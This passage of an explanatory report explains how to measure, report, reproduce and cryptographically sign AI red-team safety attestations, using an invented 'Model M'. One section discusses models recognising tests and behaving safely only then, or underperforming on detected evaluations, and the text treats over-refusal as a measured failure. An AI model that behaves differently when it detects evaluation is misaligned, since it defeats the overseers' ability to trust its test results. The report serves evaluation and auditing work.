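These calculations all treat each prompt as separate evidence. But developers often write prompts in families, by rewording one request or filling in one template. If Model M refuses a nurse's question about a lethal dose, it will probably refuse a paraphrase too, so the paraphrase adds little information.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction called the design effect:

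design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average family size, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

Suppose the developer had written Model M's 500 acceptable prompts as 50 families of ten, with *ρ* = 0.1. The design effect would be 1.9, and the 500 prompts would carry about as much information as 263 unrelated ones. The interval for over-refusal would widen to roughly 4.5% to 10.7%, and Model M would miss the pass mark it had seemed to meet. The method is approximate, and Kaur recommends also fitting a statistical model that represents the families directly.

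*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, accounts for grader error and related items together. Applied to Model M, each round of its method would draw 50 families at random from the 50, allowing repeats, pick new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity from their likely ranges, and compute the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 rounds would form the interval.

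Sampling several replies to each prompt raises a similar difficulty. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an old model. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a reply more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful replies would more directly describe what users receive, but it can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies.

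### What NIST AI 800-3 adds

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes two quantities that developers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The report is about correct answers, but the same distinction applies to harmful ones.

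The hospital's patients will send requests other than these 400 goals, so the hospital needs an interval that allows for the choice of goals as well as the variation in Model M's replies. If the model's developer wanted to know only how often it fails on these 400 goals, chance would affect only the replies, and the Wilson interval would be too wide. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population that the questions represent.

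Repeating each request can narrow the wider interval. Suppose the chance of success varies across Model M's goals along the smooth curve that matched its 3% and 15% rates. With one reply to each unaltered request, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 0.85 percentage points. Ten replies to each would reduce it to 0.45 points. Unlimited repetition would still leave 0.38 points, because the 400 goals are only a sample.

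Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. They tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and the method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages but with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the method makes more assumptions, which the evaluator should check and disclose.

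The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compares two tasks, word problems about simple tables and questions about logical fallacies, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each table problem, but their performance varied more between table problems. For Model M, the same analysis could distinguish a few goals that nearly always succeed from many that succeed occasionally. The developer could fix the few one by one, but the many would need a broader change.

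*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies mixed models to repeated runs of two safety-related benchmarks, with a separate term for each prompt. However, when data are sparse, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using Bayesian or nonparametric methods instead of relying on a single best-fit mixed model. Model M's data include only 12 successes, so its developer should use one of those methods or simply report the Wilson interval.

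### How much a clean result proves

A confidence interval gives a range for the harm rate, but the hospital may also want to know how much a clean result should change its beliefs. Kaur answers this by comparing the hypothesis that the harm rate is some elevated value *p* with the hypothesis that it is an acceptable value, *p*/2.

If each of *n* independent prompts has a chance *p* of producing a harmful reply, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Under the acceptable rate it is (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio

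Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

By Bayes' rule, the hospital should multiply its earlier odds of elevated risk by Λ. For a harm rate of 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. After 138 clean prompts, the odds have halved. If the hospital first thought the two hypotheses equally likely, it should now give the elevated rate a probability of one in three. Cutting the odds to a tenth of their original value would take 458 clean prompts.

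For small *p*, halving the odds takes about 1.39/*p* clean prompts, so rare harms require very large tests. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts are too few to halve the odds.

How small Λ should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator that considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, should require those odds to fall to one in 100 or lower. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

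The thresholds also depend on the comparison with half the rate. If the alternative were a model that never gave a harmful reply, 69 clean prompts would be enough to halve the odds of a 1% harm rate. Anyone claiming that a test "halved the odds of elevated risk" therefore has to state both rates.

Kaur also argues that at a 1% harm rate, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one harmful reply, by a factor of 1.4. Both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because 520 prompts should produce about five harmful replies at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, one harmful reply raises the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 1.54, while a clean run lowers them only to 0.77 of their earlier value. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean prompts can disprove.

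Large tests also produce many false alarms. With a specificity of 0.995, Model M's grader would wrongly flag about 500 of 100,000 harmless replies, so the developer would never see a clean result unless people checked the flagged replies.

### Whether the trials are independent

Kaur's formula assumes that trials are approximately independent, which prompts from the same family are not. Suppose the prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of *ρ* = 0.1 within each family, and the chance of harm follows a Beta distribution across families. Halving the odds at a harm rate of 1% would then take about 200 clean prompts instead of 138. If all 138 prompts always produced the same result, the test would amount to a single trial and the odds would barely change.

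Attackers who adapt to each reply violate the assumption more seriously. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Model M's testers made 3,400 failed attempts on the 340 goals they did not achieve, but these count as 340 trials at most.

On the other hand, one skilled attack campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against Model M, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of their previous value (0.1/0.9). By Kaur's calculation, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds only to two thirds.

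To judge whether an attack is a good test, the developer therefore needs to know how often it works on dangerous models and how often it works on acceptable ones. A high success rate alone is not enough. The developer can estimate the rate for dangerous models with a positive control, which is a model known to be dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

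Even if the trials were independent, their results would be little guide to how a model handles requests that differ from the test prompts. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than these figures suggest.

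### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only during the test. Kaur cites earlier research showing that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect, but gives no rate for current models. If a simple count of words can separate benchmark prompts from ordinary messages, a language model may also be able to tell them apart by their vocabulary.

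A model's score can change considerably if it recognises test material. If Model M recognised half of the 400 goals and replied safely to all of those, a harm rate of 6% in service would appear as 3% in the test. The Wilson interval would be 1.7% to 5.2%, and adding more goals of the same kind would only narrow it around the wrong value. The measured over-refusal rate could be too high, because a model that becomes more cautious during tests would refuse more acceptable prompts than it does in service.

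Clean results suffer even more, because recognition can affect every trial at once. Suppose that a dangerous model with a 1% harm rate has a 10% chance of recognising the whole test, and then gives no harmful replies. An acceptable model, with half that harm rate, behaves as usual. The dangerous model's chance of a clean run is now

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ,

which never falls below 10%, however many prompts the developer uses. After 138 clean prompts, the odds of elevated risk fall to 0.65 of their earlier value instead of 0.5. After 458 clean prompts, which should have cut the odds to a tenth, they are 1.08 times what they were at the start. Such a long clean run would be unusual even for the acceptable model, so recognition becomes an equally plausible explanation.

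A positive control may not reveal the problem. If Model M recognises tests and the control model doesn't, the control result will make the attack look more effective against Model M than it is, and the attack's failure will seem more reassuring than it should. The developer can make recognition less likely by writing prompts that resemble real messages and sending them through the interface customers use. It should also state in the attestation that its intervals assume the model behaves the same way in tests and in service.

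## Writing a report that others can reproduce

The hospital can redo the calculations for Model M only if the attestation gives the counts, the grader's error rates and the way the developer wrote the prompts. Published evaluations rarely give that much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported a result, the outside parties' reports included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' reports included none.

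The results came from a community database, so a setting that a developer published may count as missing if nobody copied it into the database. Still, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Most readers therefore have no second result for comparison and depend on what the first report contains.

### What current guidance covers

NIST's draft guideline AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software sends a fixed set of questions and grades the answers. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST appears not to have published a final version by early October. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's reporting practices include stating uncertainty, considering results for each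 item as well as averages, and qualifying claims. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers want reports to show how much each task's result varies between runs. They ran every task five times and found that AI agents often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under the same conditions. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't explain how the practices change when somebody uses the results for certification, or when to repeat a test. Both omissions matter for an attestation because strangers may rely on it for months.

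The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026) is more detailed about records. The Network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader, and to record the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and every setting. Evaluators should also tag each log to show whether it comes from a trial run or the final one.

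But the document leaves red-teaming, refusal testing and the interpretation of results out of scope, so it has no guidance on how to describe an attacker, decide which requests a model ought to refuse, or handle replies that are too dangerous to publish. Some of its advice would be wrong for a refusal test. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator may reword prompts until the model stops refusing them. If Model M's developer did that to its 500 acceptable prompts, the developer would remove the over-refusal it was trying to measure.

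McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most demanding checklist, which covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this checklist, a report should state the model version, the grading method, the uncertainty, what result would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether the developer settled this before the test. It should also describe notable disagreements about the results and state how long staff had to interpret them before release. The checklist rates the report and not the test, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a weak test.

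Appendix 3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets conditions for model tests but doesn't list the items that a report of such a test should contain. The test must be reproducible, it must support its conclusion about the tested model (internal validity), and the conclusion must hold outside the test (external validity). Companies that sign the code agree to test their safeguards under attacks such as jailbreaking, and to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. They also agree to give evaluators enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases.

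When Ulurmak and Kurban extracted results from the studies in their review, they recorded every attack result with its target model, grader, access assumptions and attempt limit, and every defence with how much it reduced usefulness. If a study omitted these details, they recorded only a narrower claim in words. They devised this short rule for reading papers, but it suits a safety attestation better than most longer guidance because it links resistance to attack with what users lose. For Model M, that loss is mainly the over-refusal rate.

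### The fields of an attestation

Together, this guidance and the sources of error in the earlier tests suggest the following fields.

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Parties and money | Readers can weigh the motives of whoever ran the test, paid for it or could edit the report |
| System | The manifest's hash and the state of each filter show which system the results describe |
| Scope | The results say little about other users, languages or products |
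| Plan | A developer that fixes the budget, grader and calculations beforehand can't choose the most flattering ones later |
| Goals and prompts | The rates depend on who wrote them, how people labelled them, and whether anyone tuned the model, attack or grader on them |
| Attacker | A weak attacker makes any model look robust, so readers need the access, the software version and the attacks not tried |
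| Attempts | The same test of Model M gives 1.6%, 3% or 15%, depending on how the developer counts |
| Grader | A new version can change the score of an unchanged model, and readers need its error rates to correct the score |
| Results | Counts by category and attempt let readers find the figure closest to their own use |
| Uncertainty | An interval shows how far luck could have moved the result, if its assumptions hold |
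| Other runs | Without them, a developer can repeat the test until it gets a good result |
| Exclusions | Leaving out awkward prompts can change a rate as much as changing the model |
| Evidence | Readers need to know which files exist, who may see them and until when |
| Known limits | The signer knows the weak points best, and should name a result that would refute the claim |

The results field needs to specify more than the name of a test. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem subset, as reported by one organisation. A result such as "15% on the attack test" should likewise be accompanied by the set of goals, the number of attempts allowed and the grader.

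For Model M, the completed report could read as follows. The new details are as invented as the rest of the example.

> Our own staff tested Model M, version 2026-08-20, from 16 to 26 September 2026, and we paid for the test. The product team read this report before publication and changed nothing. We tested the model in English as a general-purpose assistant for adults, with both filters on. The attached manifest lists the system's components. On 14 September we fixed the goals, prompts, attempt budget, graders and calculations. Staff who do not train the model wrote 400 goals, 100 each on weapons, malware, fraud and self-harm. Our attack software, version 2.3, had access only to the model's replies. It sent each request as written, then reworded it after each failure, and stopped after ten attempts or the first reply that the grader marked harmful. Each attempt was one message in a new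 conversation. The software did not try translation, images or long conversations, and we tuned it on other goals. The attack succeeded on 12 goals at the first attempt (3%, 95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%) and on 60 within ten (15%, 11.8% to 18.8%). Those 60 were 25 malware, 18 fraud, 12 weapons and 5 self-harm goals. Model M refused 35 of 500 acceptable prompts (7%, 5.1% to 9.6%), 20 of them about self-harm, and partly answered another 25. The over-refusal rate leaves out 60 prompts that fewer than four of our five annotators called acceptable, of which Model M refused 30. An attached table gives the scores for safety and usefulness. The harm grader was a language model, version 4.1. It flagged 180 of 200 replies that people had labelled harmful and passed 398 of 400 that they had labelled harmless. Most of the 200 came from an older model. Nobody has yet read all 60 flagged replies from this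 test. Allowing for the grader's errors, the success rate within ten attempts is about 12% if those errors are independent and about 16% if the grader repeats them on the same goal. On 15 September we stopped a run after 50 goals because the input filter was off, and we do not count its 11 successes. In the main run, we repeated 23 attempts that got a server error instead of a reply. Between 1 and 12 September we tested the same version with 200 other goals and a weaker attack, which succeeded on 12 goals. In that test, Model M refused 45 of 500 other acceptable prompts. Our intervals assume that the prompts are unrelated and that Model M behaves the same in tests and in service. It mentioned being tested in 7 of 3,660 replies. We will withdraw the 15% figure if a rerun of the same goals gives more than 73 successes and we cannot find a fault in that rerun. We will keep this version and all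 the files until 30 September 2028, and auditors may ask to see them.

The developer is right to exclude the stopped run's 11 successes on 50 goals (22%) from the final results, because they don't describe the system that customers use. But a developer could also stop a run because it was going badly and then find a fault to justify excluding it. The report should therefore give the partial result and the reason for stopping, and the logs should let an auditor confirm that the filter was off.

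Server errors need similar care. Politis and Pappas's rule is that an attack that failed to run is not evidence that the system resisted it. If an outage had left 100 of Model M's goals without a reply and the developer had counted them as failed attacks, the success rate would have fallen from 15% to about 11%.

The sentence about the 7 replies follows the Network's advice to report any sign that a model recognised it was being tested. A low count is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

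### Four levels of reproduction

People use "reproduce" for checks that differ greatly in cost and in what they can find.

| Check | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the hashes | The stored files and their signed hashes | Files that somebody altered or replaced later | Anything false from the start |
| Recompute the scores | The grader's verdict on every reply, and the scoring rules | Arithmetic errors, missing goals, a wrong denominator | Wrong verdicts |
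| Regrade the replies | The full text of the replies, the criteria and a grader | Grader errors and lenient criteria | Invented or hand-picked replies |
| Rerun the test | The system, the goals, the attack software and the grader | A result that came from luck, selection or a different system | Mistakes that both runs share |

Rechecking the hashes takes minutes. Recomputing the results takes little longer and can let the hospital find figures the report left out, such as how many malware goals had succeeded after three attempts. If the file contained 412 goals instead of 400, the hospital would ask about the extra 12.

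Regrading is slower because people have to read the replies. The main test of Model M produced 3,660 replies, of which the grader flagged 60 and passed 3,600. An auditor could read all 60 flagged replies and a random 300 of the passed ones, which would take 12 hours at two minutes each. If none of the 300 were harmful, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 36 of the 3,600 passed replies (1%) were harmful. The hospital could also have the replies regraded under its own policy, which might allow more detail about drug doses than the developer's.

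Stored replies aren't always enough to recheck a result. If the auditor decided that 15 of the 60 flagged replies were harmless, somebody would still have to run the remaining attempts for those goals.

Rerunning the tests is the strongest check on whether the replies are genuine, but it does not replace regrading. If the grader wrongly flags every reply that contains a disclaimer, it will do so again in the rerun, so the two results will agree even though both are wrong.

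The evidence procedure in Politis and Pappas's LLM-Attack Suite covers three of these levels. A reviewer checks the files against stored hashes, recomputes the scores from the saved output of each attack, and regenerates that output from fixed inputs. The attacks try to recover private text from the messages between a user's computer and a server. A program can compare the recovered text with the original word for word, so the procedure has no separate step for regrading. An attestation about harmful replies needs a regrading step because harm is a matter of judgement.

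One of their experiments shows why saved output is more useful than a saved score. When the attacker could also see the messages the server returns during training, the share of tokens it recovered rose only from 94.20% to 97.38%, but the share of documents it recovered without a single error rose from 13.71% to 37.77%. Readers could compute both figures from the saved output, but would miss the larger effect if they had only the token score.

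The suite also saves the messages that the attacker saw. Because this attacker only listens, researchers can later try a new attack on the same recording. But Model M's attacker adapts to each reply, so testing a new attack on Model M requires the live system.

The suite can also keep its records as a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone edits, deletes or reorders an entry, the later hashes no longer match the ones a reviewer kept. Politis and Pappas warn that an untrusted producer could alter an unsigned chain and recompute every hash. The chain is therefore useful only if the reviewer obtained a hash before the alteration, or if a signature ties the chain to a known party.

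### Why a rerun gives a different result

At Model M's temperature of 0.7, chance affects every reply. Setting the temperature to zero removes this source of variation, but the Network points out that replies still vary because of effects such as batching, in which a provider processes several customers' requests together.

Batching can change a model's reply because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which a processor adds up the terms for each request. The resulting differences are tiny, and the most likely token usually stays the same. But if "Sorry" and "Sure" are almost tied as the first word of a reply, a change in the last decimal place can change which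 one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that word. This is most likely to affect requests on the border between refusal and compliance.

The developer could reduce the variation by running the test alone on a fixed type of processor with a fixed batch size. The result would be easier to repeat but slightly less representative of the service customers get.

One language model rewords Model M's failed requests and another grades the replies, so an update to either can change the score even if Model M stays the same. The host can also affect the score. According to the Network, two companies may serve the same model with different quantisation or a different limit on conversation length. A badly configured chat template can also degrade a model in ways that an average score doesn't show. An auditor should therefore run a small trial first and investigate any large difference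 from the published result before paying for the full rerun.

Outsiders eventually can't rerun the tests, because developers withdraw old snapshots from their APIs. The hospital can then still recheck, recompute and regrade Model M's results if the files survive, but only the developer could run the old version again. This is why the example report includes a promise to keep the version for two years. Testing the successor with the same goals would be useful, but it would be a new test of a different system, so a different score wouldn't show that the old one was wrong. Shortly before withdrawing a snapshot, the developer could run both versions on the same goals on the same day, which would at least link the old results to the new ones.

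### Setting a tolerance before the rerun

Since two honest runs will differ, the parties have to decide in advance how large a difference still counts as agreement. Suppose an auditor plans to rerun the same 400 goals with the same attack. If goal *i* has a chance *qᵢ* of success within ten attempts, the number of successes in a run has the variance

Σ *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*).

Goals that always or never succeed add nothing to this sum. With the smooth curve that matched Model M's 3% and 15% rates, the sum is about 22. The difference between two runs has twice that variance, so about 95% of differences will be no larger than

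1.96 × √(2 × 22) ≈ 13 goals.

The auditor should therefore accept anything from 47 to 73 successes, which is where the 73 in the example report comes from.

If the auditor writes 400 new goals of the same kind, chance also affects which goals are in the test. The variance of each run is then 400 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 51, and the tolerance grows to about 20 goals, which allows 40 to 80 successes. A rerun of the old goals that gave 78 successes would fail by the first limit but pass by the second, so a developer who could choose the limit after seeing the result would choose the second.

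About one in 20 faithful reruns will fall outside the limits by chance, so a failure should start an investigation in which the auditor checks the manifest, compares the versions of the attack software and the grader, regrades the replies, and runs the test once more. A pass does not rule out a change in the model. If Model M's true success rate had changed to 18%, the expected count would be 72, and the rerun would pass more often than not. An auditor who wants to detect smaller changes needs more goals or several runs.

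A fixed tolerance for all tests is simpler but ignores their size. Reuel and colleagues grouped results from different organisations for the same model and measure, and 51.9% of the groups exceeded a 5% threshold for differences. Some of these differences probably come from different settings, but the missing fields make this hard to check. Chance can also contribute. In a test of 50 goals with a true rate of 15%, two runs with fresh goals would often differ by more than five percentage points.

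### What to publish and what to withhold

Others need the text of the harmful replies to regrade them, and the prompts that produced them to rerun the test. If Model M's developer published the 60 successful attacks, anyone could copy them, and some might work on other models. Publishing the prompts would also make them less useful as a test, because developers could train on them.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with bodies such as national AI safety institutes, but argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts improve the methods. A developer can also use danger as an excuse to hide a weak test or a bad result. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years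 before the drug left the market.

Much of the conflict disappears once the developer decides separately about each kind of material. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has separate sections on release controls, the protection of attack details, and access for reproducibility and auditing. Model M's developer could divide its files like this:

| Material | Public | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
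| Outcome of every attempt, under a goal number | All | All |
| The 400 goals | Category and a neutral one-line description | Full text |
| Successful attacks | General method | Full text |
| Replies marked harmful | Severity mark, with the dangerous parts removed | Full text |
| Acceptable prompts and the replies to them | Half | All |
| Grader's instructions | All but the harmful examples | All |

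With the public files, anyone could recompute the attack success rate and rerun half of the over-refusal test. Regrading or rerunning the attacks would need an auditor. The signed report can include hashes of the hidden files, so the developer can't show an auditor different ones later.

Withholding half of the acceptable prompts also helps show whether a later version was trained on the published half. If a new version refused 5 of the 250 published prompts (2%) but 18 of the 250 withheld ones (7.2%), such training would be the most likely explanation.

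An outside organisation can hold a private test set on behalf of many developers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on datasets that their developers cannot see. The programme starts with models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Such a set is harder to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer receives every prompt during the test. Companies that sign the EU code agree not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing the test messages without the evaluators' permission. The evaluator usually has to trust the company to comply, and would be wise to replace some of the prompts after each use.

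Redacted transcripts are a compromise between full text and bare scores. A good redaction keeps the reply's structure visible by replacing the removed text with a description, such as "[four steps for bypassing the login check removed]", so that readers can see whether the model refused, hesitated or complied. The report should also state how many replies contain redactions and who chose them. Otherwise a developer could remove embarrassing but harmless passages, and readers would assume they were dangerous.

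The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, omits operational details of the successful jailbreaks from its public report. The companies whose models it tested received the full version beforehand so that they could correct errors and improve their security. This is responsible, but if a company blocks the attacks before anyone repeats them, the rerun will give a lower success rate even though the original figure was right. The manifest's hashes would show that the system had changed.

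When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a national AI safety institute, and including that party's statement in the report. Readers have to trust the third party, so it should state exactly what it did and what it found. For example, it could write, "An auditor read all 60 flagged replies and a random 300 of the others, and disagreed with the grader on 17." If it wrote only "An auditor has reviewed the transcripts," the hospital couldn't tell how thorough the review was.

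## Signing, timestamping and publishing the attestation

Model M's report is still an ordinary text file that anyone with access could edit. To turn it into a signed attestation, the developer fixes its exact bytes, links them to the tested system and signs them. An outside party then confirms the date, and the developer enters the signed file in a public log and publishes everything a reader needs to check it.

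### Tying the report to the system

The exact bytes matter because computers can write the same facts in different ways. A program reads {"goals":400,"successes":60} and {"successes":60,"goals":400} as the same record, but the two have different hashes, so a signature on one won't verify on the other. Software that signs model files uses a canonical form to avoid this because the checker has to rebuild the list of hashes from the files. A report doesn't have to be rebuilt, so the developer can save it once, sign those exact bytes and send them to everyone. The hospital can then check the signature before its software interprets the file, which makes it harder for a malicious file to exploit a bug in that software.

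The next step uses in-toto, an open-source framework for signed claims about software. Its *Statement layer specification* defines a record with three main parts. The subject lists the files the claim is about, each with its hash. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim itself. For Model M, the subject is the manifest. The predicate holds the counts, intervals and other fields of the report, plus the hashes of the transcripts and other files that the developer does not publish.

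The developer has to choose the subject carefully, because in-toto applies the claim to each listed file separately and matches files by hash, regardless of name. If the developer listed the weights and the two filters as three subjects, the attestation would still apply to the weights when somebody ran them without the filters. Listing the manifest as the only subject prevents this.

A subject can also carry several hashes made with different algorithms, and under in-toto's rules it matches if any one of them does. With an old algorithm such as MD5, a dishonest developer could construct two different manifests with the same hash, so the hospital should decide beforehand which algorithms it accepts.

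### Existing predicates for test results

The in-toto project already has a predicate for test results, which contains an overall result, a list of configuration files, a link, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. SLSA, a project that defines security levels for software, describes another predicate in its *Verification summary*. A verifier uses it to state whether something passed a named policy. Neither predicate has fields for everything in a safety report.

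| What a safety report needs | Test-result predicate | Verification-summary predicate |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Hash of the subject | Hash of the subject |
| Goals, attack software and grader | Could go under configuration | Only through the attestations that the verifier used |
| Outcome for each goal | Lists of passed and failed tests | No field |
| Attempts allowed and used | No field | No field |
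| Grader's error rates and intervals | No field | No field |
| Pass mark | No field | Policy, with a verdict of passed or failed |
| Other runs and exclusions | No field | No field |

If Model M's developer put its results into the first format, the 400 goals and 500 acceptable prompts would become 900 tests. The 60 successful attacks and 35 over-refusals would appear together as 95 failures, and the 25 partial answers as warnings. A reader could not tell whether the testers had one attempt at each goal or a thousand. The developer could add its own field for the attempt budget, but in-toto's rules require checking software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise. The hospital's software could therefore accept the result without checking the budget.

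The verification summary is more useful for recording a decision about the report. Its purpose in SLSA is to let a buyer rely on a trusted party's verdict without seeing all the evidence, some of which the producer may need to keep confidential. Model M fails the hospital's pass mark for harmful compliance with a two-sided interval but passes with a one-sided bound, so readers need to know which rule was used to interpret the verdict. The summary has to identify the policy, and SLSA recommends including the policy's hash so that nobody can later swap one rule for the other. According to SLSA, a summary gives no protection against a compromised verifier.

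The developer therefore needs a new predicate type for the report itself. The in-toto project invites proposals, and its maintainers vet the types they publish. Until several developers share one type, software can check the signatures on their reports but can't compare the results.

### The signed envelope

The developer then signs the statement in a DSSE envelope. (The letters stand for Dead Simple Signing Envelope.) The envelope contains the statement, called the payload, a label for its type, and the signature. According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, the signature covers a string made up of

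"DSSEv1", the length of the type, the type, the length of the payload, and the payload,

with a space between each part and the next. The signature covers the type so that nobody can pass the file off as a different kind of document. The lengths fix where the type ends and the payload begins. If the software simply joined the two, type "ab" with payload "c" would give "abc", and so would type "a" with payload "bc". A signature on the first pair would then be valid for the second. With the lengths, the two strings are "DSSEv1 2 ab 1 c" and "DSSEv1 1 a 2 bc".

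The developer should sign as early as it can. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model soon after its creation, because a malicious insider could alter it before publication. An insider could also alter test results before they are published. Model M's test software could sign the transcripts when the run ends on 26 September, and the developer could sign the finished report a few days later.

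### Short-lived certificates and hardware keys

A traditional private key stays in use for years, and the developer has to protect it from theft that whole time. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by creating a new key for each signature.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for signing models. The signer first logs in through an identity provider, currently Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links a new public key to the signer's account and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log. The signer can then discard the private key so that no one can steal it later.

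A thief can still take over the account, and if an automated process does the signing, anyone who can edit that process can also sign. The hospital therefore has to know which account or process to expect. Sigstore's software requires the checker to name both the expected identity and its provider, because otherwise a report signed from any Google account would pass.

The alternative is to keep a long-lived key in a hardware device that signs on request and never releases the key. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) also supports such devices. A thief can't copy the key, but one who gains control of the device can keep signing false reports until someone stops them. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes limiting the damage with several levels of keys. A root key stays in hardware for years and signs only the keys below it. Those keys last for months,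 or for days to weeks if they sign individual outputs.

Short-lived certificates are probably the better choice for Model M's developer if it has no staff to manage keys. A company that already runs secure hardware may prefer not to depend on an outside identity provider, because anyone who compromised that provider could sign as any of its users.

### Timestamps and stolen keys

A date inside a signed report is only the signer's claim. To get independent evidence of the date, the developer sends a hash of its signature to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the hash and time together. The authority never sees the report. Its timestamp shows that the signature existed by that time, so nobody can backdate a report without the authority's help. The timestamp does not show when the developer wrote the report, which could have been months earlier.

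Timestamps are most valuable after someone steals a signing key. Suppose Model M's developer signs its report with a long-lived key on 30 September 2026. In March 2027, a thief copies the key and signs a report that claims no successful attacks on 400 goals and is falsely dated September 2026. Both signatures are valid. If the hospital accepts only reports with a trusted timestamp, the forgery's timestamp will be from March 2027 or later, so the hospital can reject everything signed after the theft and keep the genuine report. If nobody knows exactly when the theft happened, the hospital has to use the earliest plausible date as the cutoff.

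Sharif's draft is stricter about the keys that sign a model's individual outputs. The provider immediately removes a compromised key from its published list, and customers must reject everything signed with it. That is reasonable for outputs that customers check within minutes, but if the same rule applied to an attestation they rely on for two years, they would have to reject honest reports along with forged ones.

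A short-lived certificate will have expired by the time the hospital checks the report. The hospital therefore needs trusted evidence, such as a timestamp or a dated log entry, that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

### Entering the attestation in a log

With only a signature and a timestamp, the developer could still send the hospital one report and a regulator another, or delete a report from its website and claim it never existed. A transparency log makes both harder because it is a public record that allows new entries, but existing ones can't be removed or changed without detection.

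*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a log works for any kind of signed statement. The signer submits a statement, and the log's operator checks it against a registration policy, such as a list of accepted signers. The operator then adds the statement to the log and returns a signed receipt proving that the log contains it. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to notarisation. The operator doesn't judge whether the statement is true, and may be unable to read it, because signers can encrypt the content.

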